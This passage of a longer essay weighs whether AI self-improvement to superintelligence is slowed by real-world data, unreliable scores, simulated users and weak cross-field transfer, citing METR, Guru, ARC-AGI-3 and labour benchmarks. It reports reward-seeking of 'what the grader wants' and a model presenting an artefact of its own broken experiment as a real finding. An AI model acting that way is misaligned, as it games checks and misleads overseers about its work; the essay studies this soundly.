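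If collection took four months, a last step that began in mid-November 2027 would end in mid-May 2028 instead of mid-January. If it took a year, the step would end in January 2029. Collection takes up most of the time in both cases, so speeding up research further makes little difference. In the one-year case, doubling the speed of research would shorten the 423 days by only 7%, and even infinitely fast research would leave the year of collection. In the four-month case, collection would still take slightly more than half the time even if research took twice as long, as in Davidson's most pessimistic guess about the explosion.

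The 58 days may already include some of the work of broadening. If data collection replaced all of the roughly 25 days that half a jump of breadth takes, the four-month case would total about five months instead of six.

A company that needs new results from the world for every improvement faces a delay each time, rather than a single delay to collect data once. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) examines the mathematics of AI improving AI, and finds that progress can't race towards infinity unless the time for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. If every round requires four months of recordings, a company gets three rounds a year, however clever its AI is. Each round could still bring a bigger improvement than the one before, so progress might remain very fast, but AI would need several of these four-month rounds to go from competent surgery to surgery far beyond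 the best human's.

The most promising way to save time is to start recording earlier. If the company in AI 2027 had begun its four months of recording in July 2027, just before it had a superhuman AI researcher, it would have finished by the start of the last step and added nothing to the 58 days. Davidson's claim that messy data will do makes this easier, because the company wouldn't have to know in advance exactly what its future algorithm needed. But he expects firms to sell their data because AI will by then be able to create enormous value from it, and he says they don't sell it now because the gains are smaller. A company that asked earlier would therefore have less to offer them.

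## Whether progress can be judged from inside a data centre

An AI company with an excellent learning algorithm and all the recordings it needs still has to find out whether its system is getting better. If the system writes code, the company can test it by running it. But the company can't observe the outcome of a lawsuit or an election from inside a data centre, so it has to rely on a substitute, such as a test score. Reed argues that an AI improving itself in isolation would therefore only appear to approach superintelligence, because its scores would keep rising but its ability outside the company wouldn't keep up.

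### Goodhart's law

Reed calls this outcome a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy, where he thought statistical regularities tend to "collapse once pressure is placed upon" them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

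The simplest source of error in a score is luck. If a company trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score, it probably keeps one that was both good and lucky. Suppose ability and luck vary equally among the versions, and both follow a bell curve. If a version scores 10 points above average, then on average 5 of those points come from ability and 5 from luck. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no imperfect measure can avoid this effect. But it only slows progress, since the company still gets 5 points of real improvement.

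The other three can do more damage. A score may track ability only within the range that people have observed. Human graduates who do well on the bar exam probably have some promise as lawyers, but Reed points out that AI can outscore Stanford Law graduates on it without coming close to practising law. Someone may also raise the score directly, like a teacher who changes students' grades. Finally, a reward can attract people with other goals. In one story from colonial India, which may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

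Reed's claim depends on these three, because luck alone would leave an isolated AI improving at a reduced rate.

### Code that passes the tests

Reed's main example comes from coding, which should be one of the easiest fields to score. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI writes a fix for each problem, and software tests check whether it works. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written fixes. The fixes covered 95 of the problems and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

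The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, and the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Some of the rejected fixes broke other code or didn't solve the problem, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR also estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task about 50 minutes long when judged by the tests, but only 8 minutes long when judged by the maintainers.

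Reed concludes that a company can raise its score without producing more code that maintainers would accept. One pair of models fits this description. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on many problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its fixes, mostly because of poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. Over the whole period, acceptance seems to have risen about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score, but METR considers this weak evidence. If only the best model at each date counts, the difference falls to 4 points, with a margin of error several times larger. The study is therefore poor evidence for the Goodhart's law prediction that the gap between test scores and ability grows as companies chase the scores, though it is good evidence that the scores overstate ability.

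METR doesn't regard the gap as a limit on what AI can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Maintainers' approval is also an imperfect measure. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects accepted 73.5% of the AI submissions it examined, all of which reorganised existing code, including many that triggered new warnings from a standard code-checking tool. Reed treats the customer and the voter as the only real test, but they can also approve of bad work.

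Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that some coding tests reject valid solutions because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. It adds that such flaws have recently become easier to detect. A company with very capable AI could presumably find many more of them.

Designing a good test is harder than finding flaws in one, though. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR researchers asked models to design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

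A superintelligent AI researcher would by definition be much better at designing tests of AI research. Whether it could design a good test of legal judgement is less clear, because it would first have to know what good legal judgement looks like. Reed doubts that automated researchers could evaluate success at tasks they don't yet understand.

Davidson replies in Forethought's paper that AI can set itself difficult problems and check the answers more easily than it can solve them. This is true of a mathematical proof, where each step either follows or doesn't, but much less true of a plan to merge two companies. Anyone who could reliably tell which merger plans would succeed would already have most of the skill needed to write a good one.

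### Simulated customers

A company that can't observe a result might simulate it. One AI could play a customer and another a sales agent, and they could repeat the conversation thousands of times an hour. But someone has to measure how real customers behave to build the simulation, and measure again to check whether it is accurate.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 AI models playing customers with 451 people playing the same customers. The same AI agent served them all on 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

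The simulated customers were too easy to serve. They gave all the relevant details at the start and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. AI models also rated the service more favourably than people did. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

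More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating customers, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Zhou and colleagues also told one model how real customers differ from simulated ones. Some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, which they discovered only by comparing it with people again.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that the error in simulations varies, so a company can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. They used retail tasks from the same collection. On tasks where their agent had never succeeded with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39% of the time with Americans. Part of the first gap is probably luck, because they sorted the tasks using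 only five simulated attempts at each, and an agent that does badly in five attempts will often do a little better on the next. The agent also did worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulation was less accurate at predicting its results with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and a superintelligent AI researcher could probably build much better simulated customers. Zhou and colleagues suggest using one set of human conversations to improve a simulation and a separate set to test it. Better AI might need fewer of these conversations, but it can't do without them entirely.

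Robotics offers a way to manage with less accurate simulations. *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations*, a review of the field, describes training a robot on one task in many different simulated worlds. A robot that can cope with all of them has a good chance of coping with the real world, even though none of the simulations is an exact copy. A company could similarly train its sales agent on thousands of different simulated customers, some rude, confused or barely literate.

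This works if the designers know what to vary. Engineers already know that a robot needs to handle different weights and surfaces. It is harder to list everything that might matter about a customer, and a designer who missed something might not find out until real customers arrived.

### What people haven't done yet

Reed's more fundamental objection to simulation is that a company can't simulate some things accurately because the information "just [doesn't] exist anywhere yet". Nobody knows how much people will pay for a new product until they can buy it, and even the buyers may not know. Reed takes this idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, though he notes that Ludwig von Mises made the argument earlier.

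He compares the situation to Twilight Imperium, a complicated board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy alone, and his opponents make the plan useless within minutes of starting. He expects much the same to happen to an AI that had spent a year improving itself in a data centre.

The argument is right that an AI inside a data centre can't be certain what people will do, but neither can human experts. No campaign manager knows for certain how people will vote, and a general superintelligence only has to be much better than the best one. Much of what people do is also fairly predictable from what they did before, which is why supermarkets can usually stock enough bread. A company can test this kind of prediction inside the data centre by training an AI on records up to a certain date, then asking it what happened next.

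That test is limited because the records only cover decisions that somebody made. They include the result of the campaign a candidate ran, but not the result of the campaign an AI would have run instead. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If they build enough of them, the windmills slow the wind and the model stops being accurate. An AI that forecasts elections very well might similarly be wrong about what would happen once it ran the campaigns.

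Opponents are harder to predict because they adapt. AlphaZero could learn chess by playing only against itself partly because one player's gain in chess is always the other's loss. In politics and in Twilight Imperium, players make alliances, and whether an alliance lasts depends on what each player believes about the others. An AI that practised only against copies of itself might learn to make alliances that work well with those copies but not with other players.

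Reed also credits the AI policy researcher Herbie Bradley with the point that AI may change the tasks it is learning. If most suppliers started using AI to negotiate, records of people bargaining with people would become less useful. But human negotiators' experience would lose much of its value too, so this doesn't clearly make it harder for AI to surpass them.

The objection therefore seems fairly weak for the routine behaviour of large numbers of people, and strongest for new products and contests with adaptable opponents. Even there, a person can become an expert after a few dozen campaigns or deals. An AI that learned as efficiently would need some real experience, but much less than an entire economy provides.

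### How many real results a company needs

Davidson would choose a learning algorithm by testing candidates on varied digital tasks and a few real-world ones, while Reed doubts that these tasks would be varied enough. The game experiments by Oh and colleagues partly support both. Variety mattered in the experiments, as Reed says, but a company can create at least some of it on a computer. All the environments were games with a score, so the experiments can't show how much real-world work a company would need to include in its tests.

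The company can use statistics to estimate roughly how many real results it needs. Suppose one algorithm produces an AI that gets a good deal in 60% of negotiations, and another produces one that does so in 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the company needs about 350 real negotiations with each AI. If the second AI succeeded 90% of the time, about 30 with each would be enough. The rapid improvements that AI 2027 predicts would therefore be easier to detect than small ones.

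Simulation can reduce these numbers. If *ρ* is the correlation between simulated and real results on the same tasks, and simulated attempts are almost free, the company needs only 1 − *ρ*² times as many real ones. A correlation of 0.9 reduces 350 to about 67, but 0.5 reduces it only to about 263. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend comparing many agents in simulation and then checking with a smaller number of people whether the ranking holds. The ranking is often enough, because a company can choose the better of two algorithms without knowing exactly how good either is.

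Simulation becomes less useful over time because of Goodhart's law. When a company keeps choosing whatever does best in simulation, it tends to select AIs that exploit the simulation's mistakes, so simulated results become less correlated with real ones. The company therefore needs new real results after each round of improvement. But hundreds of copies of an AI can negotiate at the same time, so 350 negotiations take about as long as one.

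An AI company could get many of these results from its customers. Reed accepts that AI companies are their own customers for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work. For other work, a company needs less information to score an AI than to train it. A law firm that refused to hand over its files might still report which cases it won.

Reed could reply that this concedes his main point, since the AI would learn from deployment and not from inside a data centre. That's true, but he expects this learning to be laborious and expensive, with AI spreading through the economy before it becomes superintelligent. A few hundred results per round is a much smaller requirement. If that is enough in most fields, the need for real results would probably delay the last step by weeks or months where results come quickly, and by much longer where they don't.

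### Negotiating a supply contract

An AI that negotiates three-year contracts to buy batteries for a car manufacturer could learn some of the job from documents and some from simulated negotiations, but some results would only come from making real deals.

| Part of the job | Where the AI could learn it | How the company could check for improvement | Wait for a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting clauses likely to cause disputes | Old contracts and court judgments | Have it predict the outcomes of past disputes it hasn't seen | Minutes |
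| Estimating costs if metal prices change | Simulation based on past prices | Compare its estimates with what old contracts cost | Minutes |
| Choosing offers and counter-offers | Simulation, then real negotiations | Compare its prices with those human negotiators get | Weeks |
| Judging whether a supplier is bluffing | Some recordings, but mostly real negotiations | See which suppliers walk away | Weeks |
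| Choosing a supplier that will still be reliable in the third year | Old delivery records, then real contracts | Wait and see whether the batteries arrive | Three years |

Documents and simulation cover a large part of this job and might be enough to make the AI a competent negotiator. A month of real negotiations, with many copies working at once, could improve its offers and its sense of when a supplier is bluffing. The AI Futures Model's definition of general superintelligence allows three months for this sort of learning. AI 2027 allows about one month for the whole last step, so the company would need willing customers at the start.

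The third year is the difficult part. If the company scores its AI on price, the AI may learn to push suppliers so hard that they lower quality to save money, and the score will rise long before the batteries start to fail. The company could use old records to find early warning signs, such as a supplier falling behind on maintenance. But those records come from deals that people negotiated, and the signs might be different if an AI bargained much harder.

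The AI might still become better than any human negotiator at choosing reliable suppliers, even without ever receiving a score for it, because it could study thousands of completed contracts, far more than a person sees in a career. But if it signed its first contracts in December 2027, the company would have to wait until 2030 to see how the third year of those contracts went.

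## Controlled tests of transfer between fields

A company can measure transfer within days by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others, whereas it might wait years to find out how its AI's supply contracts turned out. Experimenters usually train on maths or code because a computer can check the answers. Parts of AI research are easy to check in the same way, so the results give some idea of whether a model that had practised only AI research would also get better at medicine or law. Most of the models are small because few researchers outside the big companies can afford to train large ones.

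### Training on maths alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models trained to reason step by step. Most of the models that had become good at maths hadn't carried the improvement over to other fields. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better at this than those trained with **supervised fine-tuning**, which teaches a model to imitate written examples. But the models also differed in size, design and training data, so Huan and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment.

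The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same maths problems in different ways. One copy imitated a larger model's worked solutions, after they discarded any with a wrong answer. Another copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward whenever its final answer was correct. The table gives the copies' scores out of 100.

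| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
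| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on maths improved every score in the table, but the gains were generally smaller the further a test was from maths. The model gained 26 points in maths, 15 in science and 11 in programming, but less than 3 on medical questions and less than 1 on following instructions.

Planning, which improved by 55 points, doesn't fit this pattern. Imitation improved planning just as much, even though it made the model worse at programming and medicine. The most likely explanation is that the original model could already do much of the planning but didn't know how to answer this sort of test question, and either kind of training taught it how. The rise from 10 to 28 on conversational questions may have a similar cause.

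The planning test also has a large effect on the paper's main measure of transfer. Huan and colleagues take the average percentage gain on a group of tests and divide it by the average percentage gain in maths. For the four tests of science, programming, planning and medicine, they report a result of 79.6%, which makes it look as if four-fifths of the improvement carried over. Without planning, the same formula gives about 15%. (Their published average score for these four tests, 60.0, is also wrong. The individual scores average 51.0.)

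Imitation made the models much worse at tasks other than reasoning, and part of reinforcement learning's advantage is that it did less damage. Huan and colleagues compared the models' internal activity before and after training and found that reinforcement learning had changed it less. In maths problems, the words that reinforcement learning made more likely were mostly logical connectives such as "but" and "so", whereas imitation also changed the likelihood of many words unrelated to the task. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) analyses a simplified model mathematically and describes a difference that may help explain this. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct answer equally, so a model can keep its own way of reaching one, while imitation pushes it towards the particular answer in the example.

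The medical result is the most relevant to the last step. Nearly doubling a model's maths score made it slightly better at medical exam questions, which are much closer to maths than treating a patient is.

### Familiar and unfamiliar fields

Maths may be an unusually narrow subject to train on. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compared six fields: maths, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", which means predicting what a piece of code will do without running it. Their dataset, Guru, contains 92,000 problems with checkable answers. To test transfer, they took 3,000 problems from each field and made copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. They trained each copy on a single field and tested it on all six.

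They used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and an automatic check scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then adjusts the model so that it is more likely to produce the answers that scored above the average for that problem.

Performance in maths, code and science improved even when the model had trained on a different field. Performance on logic, simulation and tables improved very little unless the model had trained on them directly. The results were similar for both model sizes.

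Cheng and colleagues think this is because the models had already seen a lot of maths, code and science in their initial training on text, so reinforcement learning in any field could bring out that knowledge. If they are right, a superintelligent AI researcher might improve fastest at the parts of medicine that textbooks cover well.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because the researchers never varied what the models had read. The fields that didn't benefit also included some of the hardest tests, and difficulty itself reduced the gains. After training in other fields, the models' scores rose easily on easy maths and programming tests but much less on harder tests in the same subjects. Scores hardly rose at all on the tests where the models had started lowest.

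Comparisons with other developers' models show how narrow the gains can be. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model trained mainly on maths, solved 47.5% of the problems in a difficult maths competition. Cheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, trained on all of Guru, solved 34.9%. But on zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house, the Guru model scored 45.2 out of 100 and Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5. Most people would expect a brilliant mathematician to be good at zebra puzzles. Because the test gives partial credit, a score this low may mean that the maths model often failed to put its answer in the required format, but that would still be a failure to adapt to a slightly different task.

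Training on harder problems can make transfer worse. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on mostly difficult maths problems instead of a mixture, its score on the competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on an easy programming test fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. An AI company that trained a model mainly on its hardest research problems might also get worse transfer to other fields.

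The easy remedy in these experiments was to train on all six fields together. A model trained this way did about as well in each field as a model trained on that field alone, and sometimes better. Adding a field therefore took little more than 3,000 problems with checkable answers. A company could probably produce that many for tax law, but probably not for running a hospital.

#### New abilities or more reliable ones

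A higher score after training can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it now solves problems more often that it could already solve sometimes. Researchers separate these by giving the model many attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of being correct, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Training that raised its success rate from 5% to 80% would make the model far more useful, but wouldn't have taught it to solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

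On the competition maths problems, Cheng and colleagues' smaller model no longer outperformed its untrained version at 64 attempts, while their larger model stayed ahead across the tested range. On zebra puzzles, which are probably rare in the pretraining data, trained models of both sizes found solutions that the untrained models didn't. The clearest gains in new ability therefore came in a field where the models had been trained directly.

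*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) concludes, more pessimistically, that rewarding correct answers mostly helps models finish their work and succeed more reliably, and rarely extends what they can solve. The number of training steps correlated only weakly (0.13) with how many new problems a model could robustly solve. This is evidence against expecting more of the same training to make a model capable in distant fields, though a different learning algorithm might not have the same weakness.

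#### Agents

Maths questions are a limited guide to jobs that involve a long series of actions. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) applies the same kind of test to agents, which act in an environment and respond to what happens. The researchers train an agent in one environment at a time and test it in all the others, where the situations, available actions and effects of those actions may be very different. Moving from AI research to law is more like this than like switching from algebra to science questions.

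The researchers train in only one environment at a time because few suitable environments are public. This makes transfer harder in the test than it would be in the last step, because the company in AI 2027 trains its AI in many environments.

### Why more varied training might help

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a mathematical account of why that variety could matter. It introduces a framework for measuring which pressures during reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. Suppose a model gets 10,000 attempts at one game. A trick that works only in that game can earn a reward 10,000 times. If the company spreads the attempts evenly over 100 games, the trick has only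 100 chances to earn a reward, while a habit that helps in every game still has 10,000. The habit might be checking one's work, which would also help a lawyer. But it could equally be working out what the grader wants, which doesn't help in treating a patient when there is no grader. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that enough variety can make this reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rare. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology to track the spread of traits that the reward doesn't target.

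The Guru models provide a rough test of whether varied training helps in fields it did not cover. Cheng and colleagues tested them on two collections of tasks from such fields, one about following instructions and one of mixed questions. The larger Guru model scored 34.3 on the mixed questions, compared with 28.8 and 28.3 for two maths-focused models of the same size, but it barely beat the better of them at following instructions. The smaller Guru model did slightly worse on both collections than a rival focused on science and maths. Six fields may not be enough variety to make much difference, and the models also differed in how much training they had received.

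### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

Models with 32 billion parameters are small by the standards of 2026, and the leading models may handle unfamiliar tasks much better. One of the best tests of this is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games without instructions. The player has to try things, notice what changes, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The games assume only very basic knowledge, so having read a lot should help less than it does on an exam.

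ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the organisation compares AI with people on its test. ARC Prize recruited about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and paid them for 90-minute sessions in which each person tried about nine games. People can solve all the games. For each level, ARC Prize calculated the median number of actions used by the people who finished it. An AI that finishes in fewer actions than this median has needed less experience of the game, so the test measures a kind of sample efficiency.

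When the test launched in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%. Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% and 100% by November.

In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games.

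Astra did this by writing down rules that nobody had told it. For each game, it invented a shorthand to record where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves it still had to make. In a separate experiment, where it could also run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze with guards. It then added rules for combat, a model of the guards' patrols, and a program to check its predictions against what happened. This is close to what people mean by learning a new subject.

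#### The gap between the setups

In the standard setup, the model starts each turn with only the notes it chose to keep from earlier turns. The adapted setup also preserves its internal reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations to fit in its memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how these two changes affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup, but Sol finished all six levels with the changes.

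Memory mattered much more than the amount of reasoning. Across its reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one. The effect doesn't seem to be unique to OpenAI's models. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands's software and 30.16% without it, though the two figures are comparable only if they come from the same games.

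So a model that scores low in the standard setup may still be able to learn new rules. The two features that helped Astra are general and contain no hints about the games. People also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with them.

The standard setup is still useful because it tests whether the model can decide for itself what to remember. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in this setup. A lawyer on a two-year case constantly has to decide what to remember, and software that condenses a few hours of play might lose something important when condensing two years of work.

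The gap also shows that a model can have an ability that stays hidden until someone removes an obstacle to using it. People did that here, but a superintelligent AI researcher could presumably do this kind of engineering itself, and much of what looks like weak transfer to other fields might then disappear quickly. Someone would first have to notice that the model was underperforming, though, which is harder in a job without a score than in a game with one.

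ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games are small, they have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. The human baseline is the median member of the public, a much lower standard than the best professional in a field. The speed of the improvement also leaves some doubt about its cause. Keeping a set of games private prevents a company from training on those exact games, but it could still build thousands of similar ones and train on them. If OpenAI did that, Astra's score would be weaker evidence of how it would handle a completely different kind of task.

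### Testing an algorithm instead of a model

These experiments measure today's trained models, but Davidson's argument is about learning algorithms that nobody has invented yet. A model that learns maths but remains mediocre at medicine is therefore not evidence against his argument. Models that master strange games support it, but only indirectly.

The Guru experiments do give him a little support. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced the GRPO algorithm in 2024 while training a model for maths. In Guru, training a model on maths did little for its logic, but using GRPO to train it on 3,000 logic puzzles worked well. However, every field in Guru had answers that software could mark right or wrong, and GRPO needed 16 attempts at each of thousands of problems, which makes it far less sample-efficient than a person.

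A stricter version of the test that Davidson proposes would provide more direct evidence. Researchers would improve an algorithm on maths and code until it needed, say, 100 times less practice than GRPO to reach the same score. They would then stop changing it and try both algorithms, with the same starting model, on reading medical scans or bargaining with people. If the new algorithm still needed about 100 times less practice there, that would be strong evidence for Davidson's view. If it needed only two or three times less, AI researchers might have to develop a better algorithm for each kind of field, which would make a last step of weeks or months much less likely. One failure wouldn't be conclusive, because another algorithm might do better, but ten failures in a row would be hard to dismiss.

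Researchers could run a smaller test with existing models by altering the ARC-AGI-3 games so that actions sometimes fail at random, results arrive many turns late and each player gets only one attempt. They could then measure people and models again. If Astra still needed half as many actions as people, there would be less reason to think that its efficiency depends on tidy, predictable rules. If people regained their lead, that would count against Davidson's hope that in-context learning can take AI from digital tasks to ordinary work, though it would leave open whether another algorithm could.

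## How far other work trails coding and AI research today

The leading AI models are already very good at coding and at some parts of AI research. If other abilities follow research ability closely, these models should be nearly as good at other work too. They also have an advantage over the AI researcher in AI 2027's story, because companies have trained them on law, finance and office work, so any remaining gap exists despite that training.

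### Task length as a measure of ability

METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a human expert needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate how long an expert takes on each task, then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The model's **time horizon** is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. If *t* is the expert's time and *h* is the horizon, the curve is:

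chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The number *β* sets how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

METR's original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, and most were about software. The time horizon on these tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields. Horizons for science questions and maths contests were similar to those for software. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model looks at a screen and clicks on things, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast.

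Epoch AI reported in 2025 that people succeeded about 73% of the time on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and typically took less than two minutes. The best AI systems succeeded a little over 40% of the time, even though similar systems could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

A field with a horizon 100 times shorter than software's needs between six and seven doublings to reach software's current level. At four months per doubling, it is a little over two years behind. That lag is long compared with AI 2027's last step, but it isn't permanent.

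By November 2026, according to Kinniment and colleagues, METR's time horizon, measured mostly on software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. They were also improving at tasks that are hard to score, but still couldn't design useful tests of AI.

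Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in task times as large as the differences between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be between 12 and 62 hours.

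Even an accurate horizon is weak evidence of how well an AI can do a whole job. METR compares an AI with an eight-hour horizon to a new hire or an outside contractor, who knows much less about the work than someone with years in the job. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on work that people have paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it.

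When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI met this standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, reports 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Some of the increase probably came from a better setup, which gave the newer models more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI that criticised their drafts.

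Fable 5 is much better at code. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave it 21 programming tasks in Rails, a toolkit for building websites, and it succeeded in 57 of 63 runs (90%). Anthropic reports that it scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test related to the coding test in METR's maintainer study, though Tech Jack Solutions says others contest this figure.

The difference between 90% and 15.8% overstates the gap between coding and other work, since a Rails task is usually much smaller than a freelance project, and some of the freelance projects involve coding. But on the Remote Labor Index, the models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so length isn't their main problem and METR's method doesn't work there. They failed at some jobs that a professional finishes quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a video game by playing it, and needed only minutes for some digital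 art and coding that would take a person hours.

The odds of success give a rougher estimate of the delay. They rose from 1:39 to about 1:5.3, a factor of 7.3, in roughly eight months. At that rate, AI would reach a 90% success rate after another 16 months, in late 2027. This trend is unreliable because it rests on only two points and the setup changed between them, but these results give no sign that AI has stopped improving at freelance work.

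AI does much better on GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work. Experts compare AI's documents, spreadsheets and slides with those made by professionals from 44 occupations. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2's work was at least as good as the professionals' in 70.9% of comparisons. The same model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval supplies the files and instructions for a self-contained task, whereas many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require skilled use of design or audio software. A single figure for how far other work trails coding would hide this difference.

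Epoch AI tried the models on its own staff's work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test of six models on 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October. Each met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that require judgement.

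One of the failures was in AI research. When asked to run a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. This mistake could waste weeks of a researcher's work, even if the code was well written.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newer models still didn't meet the employee standard. The table compares some of the same models' results in easily checked fields with their results in other work.

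| Model | Easily checked work | Other work |
|---|---|---|
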